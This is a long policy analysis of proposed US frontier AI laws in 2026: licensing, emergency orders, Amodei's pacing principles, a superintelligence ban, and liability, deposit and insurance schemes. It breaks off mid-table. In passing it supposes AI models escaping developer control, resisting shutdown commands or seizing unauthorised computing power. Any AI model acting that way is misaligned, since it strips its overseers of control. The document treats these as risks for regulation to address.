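In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to hold back Anthropic's models, because Congress had never given an agency power over their release. Legislators, campaign groups and AI companies have proposed laws to fill that gap. OpenAI's plan relied mainly on disclosure, while the strictest bill would halt advanced AI development until a new agency allowed it to resume. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

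### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's plan, published in June, would require the least of developers. According to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the company wanted Congress to copy recent state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Those laws rely on safety plans and incident reports rather than approval before release.

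OpenAI also wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would become the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. The third part of the plan covered national defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Unlike entry requirements, such defences also help against a model whose developer never dealt with the American government.

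The main attraction of OpenAI's plan is a single set of national rules. Its weakness is that CAISI could find a dangerous ability in a model and have no power to stop its release, unless Congress also let officials act on the test results.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), the most detailed of the federal bills. It would license the private organisations that assess developers, but developers would not need a licence.

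The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later training by the developer, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions, so the bill only partly closes the gap that OpenAI's o1 exposed in California's vetoed bill.

Developers fall into three tiers, and each tier has the duties of the ones below it as well as its own:

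| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Register every year; publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly audit; report every three months on risks from internal use |
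| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to register. If it kept its model for internal use, it would not have to publish a report on the model, and the Commerce Department might learn of the model only after an accident.

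Under the bill, the department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would be useful if many harmless models passed 10^26 operations. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to lower the thresholds.

As in New York, a large developer would have to file a statement and pay a fee, and the department would have no general power to refuse registration. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

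### How the licensed verifiers would work

The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own safety plan. A company with a modest plan could pass easily, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for plans. A verifier has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's plan and precautions are good enough.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show the department that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods for assessing models. It would then work with the developer that hired it as follows:

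1. The verifier sends its assessment to the developer and the department at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the department its response with the verifier's opinion, and publishes the assessment with sensitive details removed.

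A bad assessment would not by itself stop a release. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refuses access or misleads the department, but does not directly penalise one that ignores a verifier's advice, though the department's regulations might make some corrections compulsory. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then stop the model.

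Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm would be $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. The standard sets no upper limit on risk, and the people who benefit need not be the ones in danger.

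The case for licensing verifiers is that the government would not have to employ enough experts to examine every frontier model itself. The main objection is that a developer could pick a lenient verifier, as it could under Ball's scheme. The bill's remedy is similar to Ball's. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier shows that it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

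### Emergency orders

Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover all three tiers of developer. A catastrophe means a single incident that meets the harm threshold in New York's RAISE Act. The model must also have contributed to the incident in one of several ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

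The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, he would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he could skip this step if the danger was too immediate to wait. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. He could then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it if he made a new finding that the danger remained. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

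These rules would correct several faults of the June episode. Lutnick gave Anthropic no explanation, but an order under the bill would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and, where a fix was possible, what the developer should do. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

Courts would still have played little part in a case like Anthropic's. The bill lets a developer challenge a final order in federal court, but it bars almost all lawsuits against a provisional one. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and a provisional order that long would have ended before a judge could consider it. The hearing would offer limited protection in the meantime, because the Secretary who issued the order would conduct the hearing himself or choose an officer to do so.

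Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the department justified its June letter partly by the danger that foreign military intelligence could obtain the models. It could give the same reason again and argue that section 8 did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the government's reasons.

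### Other powers to block a model

Two days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to stop unsafe releases. He wanted Trump's executive order to go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that politics moved far too slowly for such a fast-moving technology. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but must meet binding safety rules because they can kill many people. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, with larger penalties for repeat violations.

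Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to get a court order before blocking a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first. In June, a rule like Anthropic's would have forced the government to show its evidence about Fable. The drawback is delay, since a judge without technical training would have to weigh that evidence while people were using the model. Anthropic's bill would also set a high threshold for potential harm, which would leave serious but smaller harms to other laws.

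Senate negotiators were working on a bill that fell between the two. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes.

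The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz stressed biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have, and by mid-September they had published no text. If developers ran the tests, a government power to block models would be of little use, because officials would depend on the companies for evidence against the companies' own models.

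Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants government review of frontier models to be mandatory, rather than voluntary as it is under Trump's order. This would amount to prior approval, like that required for new drugs, if developers had to hold back a model whenever the government objected or had not finished its review in time.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines binding federal safety standards with outside checks and public disclosure. Developers would have to report important changes within four business days and disclose how far people still supervised automated AI research. ARI argued that outsiders have no real transparency if only the developers can tell whether the standards still fit the newest models. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but it is also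 a difficulty for any binding standard, because officials would have to keep revising it as models improved. Third Way, a centrist think tank, has also proposed a power to block dangerous models.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for slower progress in AI but offered no detailed outline for a law. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went beyond both that essay and his June proposals. It named five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

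Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of the five principles for regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Developers would assess a model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies, or private organisations they licensed, would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could follow a set procedure to stop its release, or even its training and internal use. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees.

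The new idea was to make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation. This would give researchers time to study the model, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety research on models that it has judged safe to use internally.

Finally, the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness is also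 his best argument for a law, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

There is some evidence that AI development is speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

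A waiting period would be difficult to enforce. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An inspector would have to know which version wrote which code, and whether it served safety research or the next model. Embedded evaluators might be able to find out, but outsiders probably could not.

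In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the principles but doubted that audits and risk reports would constrain developers much. A developer could follow the wording of a reporting rule and still conceal important information. He also wrote that companies had not given embedded evaluators all the access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

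Another critic, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but never discussed controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei did ask for clear procedures, but the June episode shows why a developer would want them in writing first. Le Pogam also accused him of protecting incumbents.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI could become. This proposal went well beyond the company's June blueprint.

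### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. According to a summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is operating and has rules for reviewing models. Developers would then need the agency's approval. The agency would have cabinet rank, monitor frontier models at every stage, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a command to shut down.

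The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and the agency would oversee the destruction of any that existed. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company.

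Casar mainly argues that nobody should build AI too powerful for humans to control. If he is right that people could not control such a system, no licence condition would make it safe, and a ban makes more sense than a test.

The definition is a serious problem. Its first part covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some existing models might qualify, depending on which tasks a court chose. The second part is narrower and covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but officials could not safely test for it by letting a system attempt it.

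The summary gives no fixed end date for the pause. If the agency were slow to write its rules or a later government refused to fund it, development would remain illegal.

Amodei objects that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent this. Mowshowitz thought the United States was further ahead of China than Amodei allowed, which would weaken the objection. A pause in one country would still depend on other countries eventually agreeing to pause.

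### The dispute over state laws

The sponsors disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws or add to them. OpenAI and the Senate negotiators favoured replacement. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that do not single out developers. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce many of the federal duties.

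This would probably override much of New York's RAISE Act, although New York could argue that duties already in force were not "new". The bill sets no delay for the limit on state laws, but it would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety plan, register and arrange an audit. If a court held that the limit covered existing state laws, those developers might go a year without any enforceable duty to have a safety plan.

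ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that states should keep all their powers until Congress has passed and implemented a strong federal law. Even then, the paper would limit federal control to matters closely tied to national security, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In June, Anthropic said that state rules should stay unless Congress passed a law at least as strict as the one Anthropic had proposed. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

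### The proposals compared

Only the Sanders-Casar bill would require developers to get permission before they build a model. The other proposals either rely on disclosure or let the government intervene when it finds a danger:

| Proposal | Who or what must pass? | When? | Who decides? | What is the standard? | What appeal is there? | What does entry cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers covered by the state laws it copies | No approval before release | CAISI evaluates models | Safety plans and incident reports, as in the state laws | No refusal to appeal against | Compliance staff and reporting |
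| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers need a licence; large developers register | Registration before developing, deploying or operating a model; emergency orders at any time | Commerce Department | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; emergency orders need an imminent one | A hearing, then a federal court once an order is final | A fee and audits, plus a verifier for the largest |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models, through compulsory tests | When the government seeks to block a model | A court | A high threshold of harm | The government must convince a court first | Testing and security |
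| Senate draft | The most advanced models | At release | The federal government | Whether the model is unsafe | Federal court | Depends on who runs the tests |
| Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | At training, internal use and release, with a wait before a model helps build its successor | Government agencies, helped by licensed testers | Unacceptable risk, or safety that lags behind ability | Blocking must follow clear procedures | Testing, evaluators and 60 to 90 days of waiting |
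| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced AI development | Before development can resume | A new cabinet-level agency | Safe and secure development; no superintelligence | None in the sponsors' summary | Review, after a pause of unknown length |

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, who followed Trump's lead, and that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a bill. In *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, Parks (2026) also expected the issue to reach a decisive point in the new Congress.

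The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte's party will then be in the House minority. His bill may find support among Democrats, since Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the text on her official website.

Thune will lose control of the Senate's timetable and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, so the Democrats will have more influence over any new draft, including who tests the models. Gottheimer's plan for mandatory review also has better prospects with his party in the majority. ARI and Third Way still need legislators to turn their plans into bills.

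Anthropic now has a detailed position but few declared allies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside the company. Casar responded to the November essay by promoting his own bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A Democratic majority does not guarantee that a ban would pass, because party leaders have called for regulation in general rather than a halt to development.

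Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

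## Deposits, insurance and shared liability for AI developers

No country or American state appears to require an entry deposit, a surety bond or minimum capital from AI developers, and no bill appears to propose any of these. A web search in December 2026 for bills that would make developers carry liability insurance or a surety bond found none. It did find Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) and *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, which reviews bills that would expose AI companies to more lawsuits. The search could have missed a clause in a long bill, and it did not cover minimum capital separately.

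WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes federal bills that would require audits or a way to shut a model down, but mentions no money set aside for victims. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists no deposit or insurance among the duties in Anthropic's draft federal bill. New York's RAISE Act charges developers a fee, but the state spends it on the regulator.

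Researchers and campaigners have proposed other ways to make AI companies pay for disasters. A deposit is the simplest benchmark for these proposals because its cost is easy to calculate.

### What a $1 billion deposit would cost

If a law required every frontier developer to deposit $1 billion with the government at 4 per cent annual interest, a developer whose capital costs 10 per cent a year would lose the 6 per cent difference, or $60 million a year.

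Anthropic could easily afford this. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so $60 million is about eight hours' revenue. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but the deposit would cost it only $15 million a quarter. By comparison, Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that Anthropic spent about $5 billion on infrastructure and computing power in those three months.

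As with French caution money, the yearly cost of the deposit matters less than having to find the whole sum at the start. A start-up that has raised $500 million cannot post it. Its investors would have to double their stake just to meet the requirement, then put in more for chips and staff.

A $1 billion deposit can be too large for an entrant to pay and still far too small to compensate victims. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so a harm of $100 billion is within the range of known disasters. After a harm of that size, the deposit would pay victims one cent for every dollar they lost. Anthropic has already agreed to a larger payment, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could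 be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### Would the deposit make developers more careful?

A deposit can change a company's behaviour even if it is too small to cover the harm. In Texas, bonds that were much too small to pay for cleaning up old oil wells still improved small drillers' environmental records. But a deposit's effect depends on its size relative to the harm and to the cost of preventing it.

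Suppose the start-up finds investors to fund the deposit, so it has $1.5 billion to lose instead of $500 million. Its model has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $10 million would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $100 million, ten times its cost. But it would save the start-up only $0.5 million in expected payments without the deposit and $1.5 million with it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the start-up had at least $10 billion to lose.

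The deposit works better against smaller, more likely accidents. Suppose the start-up's model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $2 billion in harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the company's expected loss by $12.5 million without the deposit and $37.5 million with it, so the deposit gives the company a financial reason to take the precaution. Some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, could also make the $100 billion disaster less likely.

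The deposit would change Anthropic's incentives much less. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised more than $100 billion from its public offering and a private share sale in November. On paper, it could pay for a $100 billion harm. However, Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. If a disaster bankrupted the company, victims would have to compete with its suppliers for what remained. A separate deposit would be reserved for victims, but it would cover only the first $1 billion.

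### A model bill for strict liability

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published it in July 2026. The bill covers models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and are capable of causing a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, property damage above $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

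Victims would not have to prove that a developer had been negligent. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that such proof is impossible when only the company has access to the evidence about a model's design and safety. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that its model had acted on its own. It also could not pass the cost to a business customer by contract, because the bill voids such clauses.

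A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions of the model. Cloud providers, universities and businesses that merely use a model would be exempt.

The bill does not require developers to show that they could pay for harm, whether through insurance, a bond, a deposit or minimum capital. Its drafters recognised that the harm could be too large for victims or businesses using the model to absorb or insure against. Strict liability alone does not solve this judgment-proof problem, because a start-up with $500 million that caused $100 billion of harm would be liable for the full amount but could lose only $500 million.

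The bill helps victims if several frontier developers contributed to the dangerous model, because they could collect the full amount from the richest developer, which could then recover shares from the others. If one poor company had trained the model alone, victims would have nobody else to pursue. The bill also exempts passive investors, so the start-up's backers could lose only what they had invested.

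According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), Illinois legislators considered a bill that would limit lawsuits over mass casualties and other severe harms if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. If developers owed no damages, they would have little reason to insure against them. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, arguing that insurance probably will not work without liability. Likewise, a deposit can secure only fines if developers are not liable for damages.

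### Making rivals pay

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed "shared residual liability", under which other AI companies would pay any damages that an insolvent developer could not. He modelled it on American insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

If the start-up caused $100 billion in harm, it would first pay its $500 million. The other frontier developers would split the remaining $99.5 billion according to how risky each was. An official formula might estimate each developer's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. A developer with a 30 per cent share would owe almost $30 billion.

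The scheme would give victims access to far more money than any single deposit. It would also give each company a reason to watch its rivals and help them avoid disasters. At present, a developer that invents a better way to detect dangerous behaviour gains little from sharing it with rivals for free. If the developer had to help pay for rivals' disasters, it would benefit when they used the invention. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could agree on safety practices without fear of prosecution.

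Companies might take more risks if their rivals had to share the cost. Friedman's main safeguard against this is that a company must use up its own money first. He allows exceptions, for example if a company is close to an important safety breakthrough and its failure would make everyone less safe. It could then borrow from its rivals and repay them over time. Such an exception would encourage developers to persuade officials that they were too important to fail.

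American nuclear operators already share the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, but the law limits each operator's contribution. Friedman's article proposes no such limit, so one disaster could bankrupt several developers. A serious AI accident would probably also reduce the value of every AI company just when developers had to pay.

Inspection would be harder than in the nuclear industry. Reactor operators mostly sell power in different regions, so they have little to lose from showing each other how they run their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their research methods are among their most valuable secrets. They might accept an independent inspector, but would be reluctant to let a rival look at a model in training.

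### Catastrophe bonds

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that insurers are already excluding AI from some ordinary policies and selling separate AI cover, much as they did with cyberattacks. This may eventually create a working market for common losses, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to price them from.

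AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers seek cover from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI catastrophe bond would work as follows:

1. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer makes a yearly payment to the investors in return for their taking the risk.
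3. If a catastrophe specified in advance occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money for victims and the investors lose it.
4. If nothing happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. They would want that back, plus four to six times as much for taking on a new and poorly understood risk. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year, or $100 million to $140 million for $1 billion of cover.

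A deposit would cost the developer an average of $80 million a year, made up of $60 million for providing the deposit and $20 million for the chance of losing it, assuming the same expected loss of 2 per cent. The catastrophe bond would cost more, at $100 million to $140 million a year, but the developer would not need to find $1 billion at the start.

The bond could make developers less careful, because investors would lose their money before the developer lost its own. AI Frontiers suggests reducing this problem with an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so that safer companies would pay less. The success of this approach depends on the index being accurate, and tests of frontier models are still unreliable.

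The bond's terms must also define an AI catastrophe. The bond could pay out only after a court awards damages, but victims might then wait years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a large amount of computing power, could trigger payment sooner but might not match the harm people suffered. The article suggests combining the two, so that the event would move the money into escrow and a court would decide whether to release it.

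The first bonds would be small. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.5 per cent of a $100 billion harm. The article estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, partly because regulators might make cover a condition of a licence. Such a condition would be similar to an entry deposit, although the money at risk would belong to investors.

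### Cheaper and fairer security

A government could try to help the start-up by scaling the deposit to each developer's research spending. If the deposit were 2 per cent of yearly research spending, a company spending $50 billion would lodge $1 billion and one spending $200 million would lodge $4 million. The start-up could afford that, but having an extra $4 million at risk would hardly change its behaviour. A deposit based on how dangerous the model is would have more effect, but a small company with a dangerous model would again face a sum it could not raise.

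A surety bond avoids the need for a large sum at the start. The 3 per cent premium below is only an example, because no market exists from which to take a real price:

| Security worth $1 billion | Yearly cost | For a start-up with $500 million | Who loses money first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $60 million | It cannot post the deposit | The developer |
| Surety bond at a 3% premium | $30 million | The premium takes 6% of its funds each year | The surety, which can seek repayment from the developer |
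| Catastrophe bond | $100 million to $140 million | The payments take 20 to 28% of its funds each year | Outside investors |
| Pool of five equal deposits | $12 million for each developer | It must lodge $200 million, or 40% of its funds | All five developers |

A surety could charge Anthropic a low premium because it would expect to recover anything it paid out. It could recover at most $500 million from the start-up, so it would probably charge the start-up much more or ask for collateral. The start-up might then need a deposit to obtain the bond. But a surety that accepted the risk would have good reason to inspect the company's safety measures.

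The pool costs each member less because it provides only $1 billion for all five companies. If two had accidents in the same year, their victims would have to share that sum. Members could promise to pay after an accident, as nuclear operators do, instead of setting money aside beforehand. Friedman suggests that developers could form a mutual insurer, as many large law firms have done, and offer basic cover to members that meet minimum safety standards and more cover to those that exceed them. A start-up could join for a smaller contribution if its rivals agreed to bear some of its risk.

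### When no payment can compensate

In October 2026 an opinion article in Common Dreams called on Congress to delay public share offerings by Anthropic and other frontier developers until it had created a system of licences, independent testing, liability and financial backstops. Each licence would require insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm a company might plausibly cause. The article argued that limiting shareholders' losses to what they invest is fair only if the company's victims have some other protection. It also warned that millions of savers would have a financial interest in opposing a slowdown once their pension funds owned the shares.

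Congress did not act, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The IPO gave the company more money that it could use to pay victims, but nothing required it to set any aside for them.

The article's most serious objection is that every instrument in the table, whether a bond, insurance or a compensation fund, assumes that people can be paid after a disaster. If AI killed a large part of humanity, money could not make up for the loss, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive it. The article concluded that only licences, tests before release and a power to stop development could deal with such a danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that capping what nuclear operators must pay does not limit the damage an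 accident can cause.

Supporters of liability, such as the Future of Life Institute, reply that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is a good argument for disasters that a company could survive or partly pay for, but a much weaker one for human extinction, because the people running the company would lose their lives as well as their money. The threat of losing a deposit is unlikely to make them careful if the prospect of their own deaths has not.

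The Common Dreams article also proposed making executives personally liable if they certified a model as safe without proper care or overrode safety findings, and barring companies and insurers from paying on their behalf. Executives would have their own money at stake even if the company could not pay. But they would also have a reason to avoid asking questions whose answers might prevent them from signing.

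A deposit could do more against extreme risks if a court could make the developer forfeit part of it for breaking safety rules, before any harm occurred. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow penalties of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A $1 billion deposit would cover 100 days of penalties at the maximum rate, even if the developer had spent the rest of its money.

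## Effects on incumbents and on unlicensed development

A $1 billion deposit would keep some start-ups out of frontier AI. Even without a deposit, a licence could favour the leading developers by adding fixed costs, making newcomers wait, creating a queue for scarce assessors, or letting the leaders shape the rules. It could also lead some developers to hide their work from the regulator. The claim that licensing favours incumbents still rests mostly on argument, because the American frontier laws are too new to show which developers gave up because of them. There is more evidence about hidden development, but most of it comes from controls on chip exports.

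### Fixed compliance costs

Small developers pay nearly as much as large ones for a safety team, lawyers and a yearly audit. Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, argues that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can absorb these costs but a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot.

Few measured compliance costs are available, so this example assumes $10 million a year. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, would spend 3 per cent of its budget on compliance. A developer that spends $10 billion over the same period would spend 0.3 per cent.

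Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would exempt small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

The exemption works well for very small start-ups. It is less helpful to companies that can afford a frontier training run but have little revenue, which are the most likely challengers to the leaders. It also covers fewer firms as computing power spreads. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

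### Delay

Waiting for permission hurts a company most when it has nothing else to sell. A newcomer with $300 million in the bank and spending of $30 million a month would use up 30 per cent of its money during a three-month wait, while an incumbent could keep selling its previous model.

Castro warns that AI companies often develop models in months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. No AI regulator has taken nearly that long. The American delays of June 2026 lasted 13 to 19 days, and Chinese approvals have taken weeks to months.

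Both companies that waited in June were incumbents. Anthropic could still sell its older models, but its customers could also switch to a rival, so the delay may have helped its competitors. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, which would likewise slow the leaders but not most newcomers.

A general approval system could favour incumbents. The FDA tends to approve experienced drug companies faster because it already knows how they run their trials, and an AI regulator might likewise come to trust OpenAI sooner than an unknown laboratory. This is an inference from the drug industry, as nobody has yet observed a new American AI developer waiting for approval.

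An order to stop development could do more damage than a slow review. Amuse on X argues that a small developer's investors and engineers would leave before the case was over. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to developers of any size, and a court could rarely review one in its first 45 days. Faster court review would reduce this risk while keeping the power to issue emergency orders.

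### Scarce assessors

If a law requires an outside assessment and few organisations can carry one out, the queue limits entry even when the standard is fair. If four organisations can each assess two developers a year, the ninth developer has to wait, however safe its model is. Incumbents can book early and keep an assessor on retainer.

ARI says that an independent private market for assessing frontier developers does not yet exist. A shortage of assessors is therefore likely at first, though nobody knows how quickly new ones would appear once a law created demand.

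Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not compete with smaller ones for verifiers, because smaller ones would not need them. But the middle tier would need yearly audits, and the auditors might come from the same small pool of experts. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the assessor market every year. Amuse on X thinks the study would come too late. It wants assessors to publish their waiting times and explain rejections in writing, and suggests letting developers take valid test results from one assessor to another.

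ARI would instead have the government carry out assessments until a private market develops. This would avoid a bottleneck among private assessors, but the government could become a bottleneck itself if Congress did not fund enough staff.

### Influence over the rules

Officials who write AI standards need advice from the people who build frontier models, most of whom work for a few companies. Those companies can recommend rules that match what they already do. A rival that used a different but equally safe method might then fail to meet the standards.

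The large companies have not all asked for the same things:

| Company or group | Supported | Opposed |
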